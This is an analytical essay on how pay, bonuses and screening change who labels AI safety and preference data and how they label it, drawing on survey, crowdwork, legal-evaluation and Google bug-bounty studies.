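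Hsieh and Kocielnik acknowledge this problem, noting that earlier research found that money can undermine effort. They argue that at least part of the difference reflects who took part, because self-direction predicts the number of ideas. But a trait contributes to the selection effect only if it affects the work and the reward also changes how common it is among finishers, and their argument establishes only the first condition.

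### Surveys that know who declined

Survey researchers face a similar problem because they pay people to answer questions and worry about how those who don't respond would have answered. Unlike AI developers, they sometimes have the advantage of official records on everyone they invited.

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) used a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway drew 10,000 adults at random, and most received an online invitation. The researchers randomly varied each person's chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 for completing the survey. Turnout was 45.7% among people with no chance of winning, 47.5% among those with a 1% or 5% chance, and 51.6% among those with a 7% or 10% chance.

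The higher turnout made the sample less representative. According to official records, participants offered no incentive had earned about $570 a month more before the lockdown than the population as a whole. In the group offered the highest incentive, the gap was about $930.

Because the incentives were assigned at random, researchers can also estimate what the extra participants were like. Among people who answered without an incentive, 3.4% had been furloughed or become unemployed, compared with about 6.8% in the high-incentive group. Per 100 people invited, that is 1.6 out of 45.7 participants without an incentive and 3.5 out of 51.6 with a high one. About 1.9 of the 5.9 extra participants must therefore have been furloughed or become unemployed. Dutz and colleagues put the exact share at 32.3%, nearly ten times the rate among people who would have answered anyway.

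The size of this difference is uncertain. The standard error on the 32.3% is about 10 percentage points, and the same method gives an impossible 102% for the extra participants' employment rate before the lockdown. But there is strong evidence across several measures that they differed.

The calculation assumes monotonicity and that the incentive does not change people's answers. Dutz and colleagues could check the second assumption against official records. When people were asked whether they had applied for unemployment benefits, 98% of answers matched the records, and the match hardly varied with the incentive, so the Norwegian result is clean evidence of selection. Whether an answer is harmful is a judgment, though, and a prize draw could well change how a rater labels it, with no official record to check the label against.

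The usual weights could do little to correct the sample, because the extra participants did not differ detectably from the others in age, gender, schooling or immigration status. In the high-incentive group, weighting by these traits made one error worse, raising the overestimate of job losses from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. A developer who balances raters by age and country may have the same problem.

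How people hear about an offer also affects who accepts it. Incentives and reminder emails changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation but thought the reward too small from people who never noticed it. If the same holds for raters, a platform that advertises more widely will recruit different people from one that raises its rates, even if both recruit the same number.

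Safety judgements depend more on attitudes than on circumstances such as employment. Wing (2019), in *What Can Instrumental Variables Tell Us About Nonresponse In Household Surveys*, also found selection on attitudes. In a 2011 Swiss election survey that assigned incentives at random, the incentives raised response rates substantially and brought in people with more nationalist opinions than those who would have answered anyway. Weighting the respondents to match the target population's recorded characteristics did not account for the difference.

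This is the survey result closest to safety labelling, since a person's views on immigration could plausibly affect whether they see a remark about foreigners as hateful. The evidence for it is weaker than for the Norwegian result, because no official record lists people's opinions, so Wing has to assume that the payment didn't change the opinions people stated. That assumption seems reasonable for a small gift from a survey team, but less reasonable for a bonus from a company whose product the person is rating.

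### When more pay brings no more people

Other experiments found that the advertised amount hardly mattered. Zhong, Deck and Henderson (2024), in *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments?*, emailed 1,734 people in a University of Alabama subject pool, mostly business students, and offered each a random fee between $5 and $15 for attending a half-hour study. 7.2% signed up, and the fee had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had expected turnout to rise from about 10% to about 25% across that range.

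They then asked people in person as they left another study, and recruited 30 of 32 for $5 and 29 of 30 for $10, which left almost no room for a higher fee to help. At a second university, raising the fee from $7 to $15 made no significant difference. They also offered another 96 people up to $100 and found weak evidence that the highest offers had an effect, but only seven of the 96 signed up.

These results conflict with the surveys less than they seem to. The main Alabama estimate is that raising the reward from $5 to $15 increases sign-ups by 1.1 percentage points from a base of about 6.5%. This is a rise of about 17%, slightly more than the 13% in Norway. But there were only 125 sign-ups, so the estimate is consistent with anything from a moderate fall to a doubling. Dutz and colleagues re-analysed an earlier study that found little sign of selection, and showed that it was also too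 small to detect meaningful differences on all but one of its measures.

Also, Zhong and colleagues measured only how many people came, while the selection effect depends on the mix of people. If a higher fee attracted ten keen students and put off ten others, turnout would stay the same but the group would change. Turnout could also double without changing the mix.

Still, the Alabama results suggest that raising pay doesn't always greatly change who takes part. The students belonged to an established pool, had to come at a fixed time, and could earn more money during the study, so a few extra dollars for turning up may not have affected their decision much. For a rater choosing between platforms, the hourly rate may apply to weeks of work and perhaps determine their main income. The rate probably matters more in that case, but these experiments don't test it.

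### Requesters choose too

The requester, the company or researcher who posts the work, also affects who takes part. Hsieh and Kocielnik admitted only US workers who had completed more than 50 tasks and had more than 90% of their past submissions accepted, so they varied the reward only within this group.

AI developers screen more heavily. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 human comparisons of AI answers. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. The project also removed raters who performed badly. OpenAI's cut-off, described earlier, went further by selecting raters who agreed with InstructGPT's designers.

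A screen like that can hide much of pay's effect on who applies. Suppose 100 people apply at low pay, 60 of them strict about harmful answers and 40 lenient. At high pay, 300 apply, 120 of them strict and 180 lenient. The developer's staff are strict, so their agreement test passes 80% of strict applicants and 20% of lenient ones.

| | Strict applicants | Lenient applicants | Strict share before the test | Strict share after the test |
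|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pay | 60 | 40 | 60% | 86% |
| High pay | 120 | 180 | 40% | 73% |

Higher pay lowers the share of strict judges by 20 points among applicants but by only 13 points among those hired. If the developer still needs only 56 people, as it did at low pay, it could give the larger pool of applicants a harder test and end up with a stricter group than before. The selection effect can therefore change size, or even direction, depending on what the developer does with the extra applicants.

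The test selects only for the trait it measures. People who strongly want the reward have good reason to work out which answers the staff want and give those answers until they are hired. They may pass a test of agreement with the staff more easily than a careful person who honestly disagrees.

### Screening the labels as well as the people

Selection can continue after people have given their judgements. For each task, Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings that agreed most and averaged them. If those three differed by more than two points, the researchers discarded the task.

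Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2. The procedure keeps the first three ratings and labels the first answer as better. The final label doesn't reflect the ratings of the two people, 40% of the raters, who preferred the second answer.

When a majority vote sets each label, a change in the crowd is harder to see at first and then appears more abruptly. For example, if five raters are drawn at random for each task and newcomers always disagree with existing raters on a borderline question, newcomers who make up 20% of the crowd would decide the label on about 6% of such tasks. Doubling their share to 40% would raise that to about 32%, more than a fivefold increase.

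Wang and colleagues report high agreement between raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). They attribute this partly to recruitment and quality control and partly to the removal of outliers and disputed tasks. The kappa therefore describes the labels that remained after this removal, and is weaker evidence of how far the original raters agreed.

### What the datasets record

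To measure a selection effect, a dataset would need to show what each person was offered, who declined, who failed the screening and who gave which label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives more detail than many projects about where its raters came from. It had more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, and Wang and colleagues list the share from each. They describe pay policies but don't give amounts. Scale AI, which supplied most of the raters, sets pay by project, skill and local living costs. Translated, which supplied the multilingual raters, pays active raters at least their local minimum wage.

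Under Scale AI's policy, pay, skill and country vary together. About 57% of the raters for general questions were in the United States, while 25% of the raters for code were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. Any difference between the two groups' judgements could come from their pay, their country, their skill or the material they rated.

The dataset does contain one striking difference between suppliers. Scale AI's raters usually said that one answer was clearly better, so their ratings cluster near −2 and 2, while Translated's raters more often said that the answers were close, so theirs cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. They also point out that the multilingual questions may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. The two companies may also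 have recruited different people, and pay may have played a part in that. Because the two groups rated different questions, we can't tell from the data which of these explanations are right. If both groups had rated the same questions, a remaining difference would show only that the supplier mattered, not that pay was the reason.

The dataset contains few records of raters' refusals, because the researchers dropped a task if even one rater said that neither answer was valid. They also removed potentially unsafe questions and answers before any rater saw them. That protects raters, but as a result one of the larger open preference datasets provides little evidence of how its raters would judge harmful material.

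### Paid and unpaid lawyers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison needed to answer this question. In the study, 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work on the same set of 30 tasks. Forty came through the data company Snorkel AI and typically earned $100 to $150 an hour. The other 11 worked at two large US law firms and took part through their firms' *pro bono* programmes, without extra pay.

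However, Yang and colleagues do not compare the paid lawyers with the unpaid ones, since they were studying whether lawyers judge better by scoring against a list of criteria or by choosing between two documents. They break down their results by type of legal task, years of experience and time spent. Such a comparison would not isolate the effect of pay anyway, because the unpaid lawyers all worked at large firms, while the paid ones had more varied backgrounds. Lawyers who help through an employer's programme may also have reasons for taking part that are unrelated to the lack of a fee.

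The paper's cost estimate implies that the groups did differ in how many hours each lawyer worked. It values law-firm time at $1,000 an hour and Snorkel AI time at $125, for a total of $48,500 over about 242 hours. At those rates, the unpaid law-firm lawyers would have contributed about 21 hours. They made up 22% of the people but did about 9% of the work, or roughly two hours each compared with five and a half for the paid lawyers.

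A reward can also change an average label by changing how many answers each person labels. The example with careful raters and reward-seekers assumed that everyone labels the same number. But people paid by the hour have a reason to stay longer, so their views count for more in the pooled data even if the same people take part. It is unclear whether the fee caused the difference here, because lawyers at large firms may just have had less time.

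*JudgmentBench* also records refusals, which is rare. Lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise, and the share who did so ranged from zero on two litigation tasks to 22% on summarising a credit agreement, so each task has a slightly different group of judges. Paying lawyers more for finishing more tasks would probably reduce skipping, and so add verdicts from lawyers working outside their expertise.

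The difference by experience gives an idea of how much the mix of lawyers could matter. Yang and colleagues had an AI model write each document at one of three intended levels of quality. When choosing between two documents, lawyers with four to seven years of experience picked the one meant to be better 74% of the time, compared with 56% for lawyers with 20 or more years. Snorkel AI's pay rates depended partly on seniority, and a change in those rates that attracted more senior lawyers could lower the average by several percentage points even if no individual judged differently.

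That would not necessarily make the judgements worse. The document meant to be better was also the longer one in 99% of pairs. When the researchers reversed the lengths and asked 12 returning lawyers to judge again, the lawyers' preference for the document meant to be better fell from 70% to 44%. The senior lawyers may have been worse at spotting quality, or less impressed by length.

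## Does the reward change how the same people judge?

A pay rise can change the average label even if it brings in no new raters and drives none away. The existing raters may take more or less care, and so make fewer or more random mistakes. They may also lean towards a different verdict, for example by calling more borderline answers harmful. Or the same people may collect the pay but have a chatbot do the judging.

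A drop in random mistakes can look like a change of opinion. Suppose a careful reader would flag 10% of a set of answers, and a rater who doesn't read an answer flips a coin to decide whether to flag it. Raters who read 80% of the answers flag 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. If a bonus gets them to read 95%, they flag 12%. The developer might conclude that the bonus made raters more lenient, when it only made them read more of the answers.

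Answers that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless help distinguish carelessness from a stricter standard. If careful raters flag 90% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones, raters who read only 80% of the answers and flag half of the rest at random will flag 82% and 18%. Carelessness brings the two rates closer together, while a stricter standard raises both.

No published experiment appears to have randomised pay for safety labels. The nearest evidence comes from tasks such as finding typos, comparing images and checking figures. Because the researchers knew the right answers, those experiments measure well how carefully people worked, but they are much less informative about judgements on which reasonable people differ.

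### Bonuses announced after people have joined

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread articles into which the researchers had inserted 20 typos. All the workers saw the same description and $0.50 fee before accepting the task. The researchers then randomly assigned them to receive no bonus, a guaranteed $1 bonus, or a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. Similar numbers finished in each group, so the differences between groups are good estimates of the behaviour effect.

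Under the usual terms, both bonuses led workers to find about 1.3 more typos on average. The conditional bonus cost $0.97 per worker including the fee, compared with $1.50 for the certain one.

Workers got the guaranteed bonus whatever they did, yet it improved their work. Ho and colleagues think this is because no payment on Mechanical Turk is really certain. A requester can reject the work, and the worker then loses the money and gets a lower approval rating. To test this explanation, the researchers promised half the workers that they would be paid if they found just one typo. Among workers with no bonus, this promise reduced the number of typos found by 1.5. A developer who pays raters a flat wage but drops those whose labels look wrong is therefore also running an incentive scheme, and a higher wage gives the raters more to lose.

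The size of the bonus also mattered. In a follow-up with 451 workers, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more typos found, but a $0.05 bonus did little. Asking workers to find every typo that others found didn't clearly improve results, perhaps because some thought the target was out of reach and gave up.

In another of the experiments, workers spotted differences between images and saw the pay before accepting. Ho and colleagues recruited a pool of people willing to hear about future tasks, then showed 800 of them one of four pay offers each, assigned at random. A conditional bonus again produced the best work, and a high flat fee produced better work than a low one. Similar numbers of people completed the task under each offer, but selection may still have contributed, because people could decline after seeing the pay.

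### When trying harder doesn't help

Ho and colleagues found no clear overall benefit from bonuses in two further tasks, where they assigned pay after workers had accepted. In handwriting recognition, workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of words right, leaving little room to improve. They had plenty of room in audio transcription, where they got only 75.4% right, but the speakers had strong accents and listening harder didn't seem to help.

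The researchers suggest running a small pilot at a flat fee before offering a bonus, to see whether people who spend longer do better. In proofreading, workers who spent longer found more typos, about 0.42 for each extra minute, while in the handwriting and audio tasks time and quality were not significantly related. The check is imperfect because it compares different people, and slower workers may do better because they are more conscientious.

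Safety labelling probably includes both kinds of task. Finding one dangerous instruction in a long conversation is like proofreading, and a rater who reads more carefully is more likely to find it. Deciding whether a joke is hateful may be more like making out an accent, since more thought might not settle it.

More recent experiments on data labelling found small effects or none. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people to judge from 100 photographs whether building entrances were barrier-free for wheelchair users. After people agreed to take part, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group £3 if at least eight of ten randomly selected answers were right. Those people spent 27% longer on each image and were 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the others.

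Detailed rules raised scores much more than the bonus did. People who received them were marked right 85.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for people told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. But the detailed rules were also used to decide which answers were right. They require a ramp to have a handrail, so someone with the vaguer instructions could sensibly accept a ramp without one and be marked wrong. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people who had the full rules, which makes sense because a bonus can't help people meet a standard they haven't been told about.

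In a larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. Just before the task, a random half of them saw a screen offering an extra £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

| Experiment | Task | People | Bonus and basic fee | Result |
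|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Proofreading | 1,000 | $1 on top of $0.50 | 1.3 more typos found, out of 20 |
| Ho and colleagues | Handwriting | 220 | $1 on top of $0.50 | No clear overall effect |
| Ho and colleagues | Audio transcription | 400 | $1 on top of $0.50 | No clear effect |
| Laux and colleagues | Judging wheelchair access | 307 | £3 on top of £4.50 | Accuracy 1.9 points higher |
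| Beck and colleagues | Checking emissions figures | 2,784 | £0.75 on top of £1.95, for the top 10% | No meaningful effect |

All five experiments assigned the bonus after people had joined. Beck and colleagues' result is only weak evidence against bonuses in general, because their bonus was worth just 7.5p per person on average, or about 4% of the fee. Ability probably also limited how well people did, since they caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules.

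Higher pay may also make people judge less accurately. Nesta's *What improves the performance of crowdworkers analysing tweets for disaster relief* reports that it did so in an experiment on labelling tweets about disasters. However, the researchers had trouble recruiting enough people and had to change the study's aim partway through.

### When one verdict costs more than another

Beck and colleagues randomly required some workers to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while others only had to click. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more real errors and raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

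The basic fee was the same in both groups, but typing takes time, so the requirement means that someone paid a fixed fee per task earns less per hour when giving one of the two verdicts. A platform creates the same kind of incentive if it asks raters to justify every "harmful" label in writing but lets them pass an answer with one click. Raising the fee per task might even strengthen the incentive, because raters would then lose more earnings from other tasks for every minute they spend on a justification.

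The workers in Beck and colleagues' study also differed in their attitudes to AI, which a bonus would be unlikely to change. Those who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. If higher pay attracted more AI enthusiasts to a platform, its raters might miss more errors, and this selection effect would look like carelessness.

### More pay, more labels

In 2009 Mason and Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk with different levels of pay per task. Workers who earned more per task completed more tasks, but didn't do them any better. Mason and Watts suggest that workers paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they didn't feel better paid.

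Ho and colleagues reconcile this with their own results by noting that earlier experiments used easy tasks or gave workers extra guidance. People who already know what counts as acceptable work have less reason to do better than that when they are paid more.

As with the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, people who do more work count for more in the pooled average. Suppose one rater flags 50% of answers and gives 100 labels at either pay rate, while another flags 30% and gives 100 labels at the low rate but 300 at the high one. Raising pay lowers the pooled average from 40% to 35%, although the raters are the same and neither judges any answer differently. Averaging each rater's labels first, and then averaging across raters, would keep the result at 40%.

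The form of payment may matter as much as the amount. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers on several payment schemes and concluded that requesters could use financial incentives to trade quality for speed. Mason and Watts found that paying by quota produced better work for less money than paying an equivalent piece rate.

### Paying for care that nobody can see

A company can pay raters for each typo they find, but when it asks which of two answers they prefer, there is often no correct choice to reward. Liu and colleagues analyse what a company can do in this case. In their model, a rater reads a given pair of answers with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A rater who reads the pair prefers the first answer with probability p, the share of the population who would prefer it. The company wants η to be high but can't observe it.

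One option is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. If pₑ is the probability that the expert prefers the first answer, the probability of agreement is

(1 + cη)/2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½).

On clear questions this works reasonably well. If p and pₑ are both 0.8, c is 0.36, so a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 68% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. But if p and pₑ are both 0.6, the careful rater agrees only 52% of the time, and the company would need thousands of checks to tell the two raters apart.

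For three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need about 100 to 500 checks per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that could afford that many expert checks could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

Liu and colleagues prefer a self-consistency check, in which the rater unknowingly labels some pairs twice. Even a careful rater may occasionally change their mind, and the model sets the probability of this at δ/2. The two labels then match with probability

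(1 + (1 − δ)η)/2.

With δ at 0.02, a fully careful rater matches their own earlier label 99% of the time, while a rater who labels at random still matches 50% of the time. These rates are the same however divided the public is, so the check is most useful on contested questions, where experts help least.

The formula assumes that a rater who reads a pair the first time also reads it the second time. If raters instead decide afresh each time whether to read, both labels are careful with probability only η². A rater who reads 80% of pairs would then match their earlier labels about 81% of the time, rather than the 89% the formula predicts. A company using the formula would conclude that this rater reads only 64% of pairs.

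A more serious problem is that people can be consistent without being careful. A rater who marks every answer as safe is perfectly consistent, and so is one who copies the verdicts of a chatbot that always gives the same reply. Measuring self-consistency can expose random answers, but not a steady bias towards one verdict or a change in who does the work. Paying for consistency rewards raters for adopting a simple rule and sticking to it. Some requesters do pay for it. For *CRACKS* (2024), a dataset of labelled geological images, workers could earn $1 for each batch in which their consistency passed a threshold, up to $20 on top of about $71.

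### What the two contracts achieve

Liu and colleagues then ask how the company should turn these checks into pay. A binary contract has two bonus levels, and the higher one might require at least 45 of 50 repeated labels to match. A linear contract pays more for each additional match. They compare both with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how much care the rater takes.

Neither contract reaches the ideal, because raters dislike risk. A careful rater can miss a bonus through bad luck, and the company has to compensate them for that possibility. With n checks, the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to

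- 1/√(I n log n) under the best binary contract
- 1/(I n) under the best linear contract

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one check reveals about the rater's care. Making four times as many checks cuts the linear contract's shortfall to about a quarter, but the binary contract's to only a little under a half. Liu and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract can improve on the linear rate.

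The binary contract does worse because it rewards extra care only near the threshold. A rater who is almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail gains little by reading more. Under a linear contract, each additional match increases the rater's pay, and good and bad luck average out as the number of checks grows.

The quality of the checks also matters. The Fisher information is c²/(1 − c²η²), where c is the multiplier on η in either agreement formula. If the company wants raters to read 90% of pairs, and p and pₑ are both 0.8 throughout, one repeated label carries about 30 times as much information as one expert check. Under a linear contract, the company would therefore need about 30 times as many expert checks as repeated labels for the same result.

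The model explains how much effort a rater makes, but not who chooses to become a rater. It has a single representative rater, and its only condition for joining is that the contract be worth at least as much to that rater as turning it down. Real raters differ, and a linear contract should appeal most to people who find it easy to be careful, much as piece rates helped Safelite attract productive workers.

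### Bonuses for agreeing with other people

A company without experts might pay raters for agreeing with one another. Suppose each rater gets a 10-cent bonus for matching one other rater, chosen at random. If a rater thinks an answer is unsafe but expects 70% of the others to call it safe, an honest "unsafe" earns 3 cents on average and "safe" earns 7. The rater can therefore expect to gain 4 cents by giving a verdict they think is wrong.

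More generally, if a rater expects a share q of the others to disagree with them, switching gains them 2q − 1 of the bonus on average. Some people will still answer honestly because they value honesty more than a few cents, but a bigger bonus will lead more people to switch. The incentive to switch is stronger when the bonus depends on matching a majority. With five other raters, the gain in the example rises from 0.4 to about 0.67 of the bonus.

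This can raise agreement among raters while making the data worse. If 70% of raters think the answer is safe and everyone is honest, two randomly chosen raters agree 58% of the time. If the other 30% all switch, agreement rises to 100%, but the data no longer show that those raters saw a problem. Raters also stop judging independently, because each person's best answer now depends on what they expect others to do.

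Payments for agreement can still improve accuracy when most people are right. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested 14 incentive schemes, and Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes their results. Workers in the control group gave 2.08 correct answers on average. A penalty for disagreeing with other workers added almost half a correct answer, and so did the Bayesian truth serum. The truth serum asks people to give their own answers and predict other people's, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted. For safety labels, it is more promising than the penalty because it can reward a minority view if that view is more common than people predicted.

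Companies can also hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Raters who can't tell which are which have a reason to take care with all of them. But a fair test question needs an answer that is hard to dispute, so most will be clear cases, and doing well on those is little evidence of how someone judges borderline ones. Borderline test questions reward raters for guessing what the staff think, as does a hiring test that measures agreement with staff. That may be useful when raters are meant to apply a fixed policy, but it is a poor way to find out what they themselves consider harmful.

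### When a chatbot does the judging

Estimates of chatbot use among crowd workers vary with the method. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific, a research recruitment platform, between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text that they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. According to Stanford's business school, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used chatbots in some of their survey work. The two figures are compatible because the first covers use in particular studies, while the second covers any past use.

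In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed chatbot use. The true number is probably higher, because researchers may miss it, and those with more than five years of experience reported it more often (60%). Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

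All these figures concern written answers, and none of the studies measured how often people use chatbots to choose a label. Raters who only click have less to gain from using a chatbot, because clicking is already quick, but a long conversation takes time to read and a chatbot can summarise it in seconds. This use is also harder to detect, since a click looks the same whether the person or a chatbot chose the label. The people caught in the keystroke study gave less consistent answers on its questionnaires, which suggests that some of them were careless when they only had to tick boxes.

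Better pay might reduce chatbot use if people use chatbots mainly to get through badly paid work quickly and would fear losing a well-paid job. But a bonus for accuracy also gives raters a reason to use a chatbot if it improves their scores. In the keystroke study, people who had apparently used outside help outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A developer who saw such an improvement after introducing a bonus might wrongly conclude that the raters were taking more care.

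Raters who use the same chatbot could produce labels that agree because they come from the same model. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that chatbots make workers' output more alike. If three of five raters submit the same chatbot's answer, that answer decides the majority vote.

Even raters who do look at the material may defer to a chatbot. In a 410-person experiment for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers openly showed crowd workers a model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions made people more confident, but not faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Models scored much higher when evaluated against these labels than against labels from people working alone. In a safety evaluation, that would make a model look safer even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

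### Distressing material and the rater's state

Some safety work is unpleasant, and higher pay may lead people to do more of it. Laux and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI outsourced the labelling of violent, hateful and sexually abusive text to workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour. Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 crowd workers, 15 task designers and 3 platform representatives about this kind of work for *Worker Discretion Advised*. The workers wanted clear, specific warnings and a real choice about which tasks to accept. Some task designers feared that detailed warnings would deter workers.

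A warning mainly affects who takes part, while the material itself may affect how they judge. Higher pay could therefore change someone's later verdicts by persuading them to accept a task despite the warning, or to continue for another three hours. The material might numb them, so they flag less, or make them more alert to harm, so they flag more.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing such an answer by d, the average probability across all labels rises by f × d. For example, if f is 20% and d is 15 percentage points, it rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove this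 bias, because the errors all go in the same direction.

The figures in that example are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no results yet. Most of the evidence that such work is distressing comes from content moderation, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Testing this would require rating histories that only companies hold, and following the same raters over time, because those who last for months may differ from those who quit after a week.

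Their planned pilot study would check whether their measures of emotional style are reliable by putting 200 prompts, some about grief, abuse or loneliness and others neutral, to three versions of the same open model from different stages of training. They acknowledge that the pilot can't test whether raters' distress affects their judgements. GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the preference labels for part of that model's training.

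## Do prizes and bounties work differently for people who choose to test AI systems?

A rating project needs raters who represent a particular group, whether the general public or the staff who wrote the safety policy, so an influx of unusual raters is usually a problem. Developers use opt-in testers to find the worst thing a system will do and how many kinds of failure it has, and unusual people may be the ones who discover this. The whole purpose of a bounty can therefore be to create a selection effect that would bias a set of labels.

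### The average finding and the worst one

Suppose 100 testers each report the most serious failure they can find, and the developer scores each one's severity from 0 to 10. The average is 2 and the worst failure scores 5. A bigger prize then attracts one more tester, who finds a failure that scores 9. The worst known failure goes from 5 to 9, but the average rises only from 2 to 2.07, so a developer who tracked the average would hardly notice the most valuable tester. If the prize had instead attracted ten people who each found a failure scoring 1, the average would have fallen to 1.91 and the worst failure would still score 5.

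The split into a behaviour effect and a selection effect still works when the measure is the worst finding instead of the average. Suppose the bigger prize also makes the original 100 testers try harder, so their worst finding rises from 5 to 7. The behaviour effect is then 2 points, and the newcomer's 9 adds a selection effect of 2 more points. If the newcomer had found only a 6, the selection effect would be zero, because the original group had already found a 7.

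A reward can improve a test just by attracting more of the same kind of people. If each tester independently has a 1% chance of finding a particular failure, 100 testers have a 63% chance of finding it and 200 have an 87% chance. The gain is smaller if they all try the same ideas. By contrast, doubling the number of raters without changing the mix of people doesn't change the expected average label.

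Unusual testers are also less of a risk than unusual raters because the developer can check what testers report. A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, but a careless label usually goes straight into the data.

### When Google tripled its top bounty

The best evidence on how testers respond to larger rewards comes from software security. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied a Google programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. The programme's rates had not changed substantially since 2013 when, in July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems, called Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the lowest tier hardly changed.

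The researchers counted 957 distinct bugs reported by 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. They excluded bugs linked to special grants and events. They ended the count there because rival companies raised their rewards the following year and AI tools for bug hunting spread.

| | Bugs per month before | Bugs per month after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Elasticity |
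|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |

The elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward per bug. An elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the reward would go with about 21% more bugs. The Tier 0 estimate of 7.24 is by far the largest, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 to 32.4. The increase in Tier 0 discoveries is striking but based on very few bugs. The published shares imply that researchers found roughly six in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it.

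These elasticities need careful interpretation because the average reward depends on what researchers find as well as what Google offers. If researchers switch to more valuable targets, the average payment rises even if Google's rates stay the same. In two other Google programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although posted rewards did not change. An elasticity based on posted rates instead of average payments could be quite different.

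To test whether the higher reward caused the increase, Wang and colleagues looked for a sudden jump in July 2024 beyond any existing trend. They found a jump of about 2.3 a month in Tier 0 bugs. The evidence for a jump in reports of exceptional merit was weaker, and the estimate for all bugs was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When they left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme and publicity that October, the overall increase disappeared but the increases in Tier 0 and exceptional reports remained. The two comparison programmes showed no significant change. So it is fairly likely that the higher reward produced more of the most valuable findings, but much less clear that it produced more findings overall.

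Google redrew the categories in its reward table at the same time and added a column for Tier 0. If reviewers classified later bugs differently, some of the Tier 0 increase could be relabelling. Relabelling probably doesn't explain all of it, since reviewers judge merit separately and exceptional reports tripled.

The new rates also moved people away from other targets. Bugs in Tier 2, which covers Google's ordinary applications, fell from about 29% of the total to 14%, or from roughly ten a month to seven. Google may well have been happy with that, but a developer who wants wide coverage should expect a large prize for one kind of failure to make people search less for others.

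### Are new researchers the same as a selection effect?

Wang and colleagues separated bugs reported by veterans, who had submitted at least one report before the change, from those reported by newcomers, whose first report came after it. Veterans contributed more Tier 0 and exceptional reports than before. Newcomers also contributed more, even though about the same number of people joined each month, because a small group of them was much more productive in its first six months than earlier cohorts had been. No single person accounted for the increase, and none of the highly productive newcomers had moved over from another Google programme.

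The selection effect depends on who would have taken part at the old reward, which a person's joining date does not show. The veterans' response is therefore not necessarily the behaviour effect, nor is the newcomers' contribution necessarily the selection effect. The split between veterans and newcomers is closer to economists' distinction between the intensive margin (more from existing workers) and the extensive margin (more from new ones).

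| | Would have taken part at the old reward | Took part because of the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Veteran | Finds more or better bugs: behaviour effect | Had stopped and came back: selection effect |
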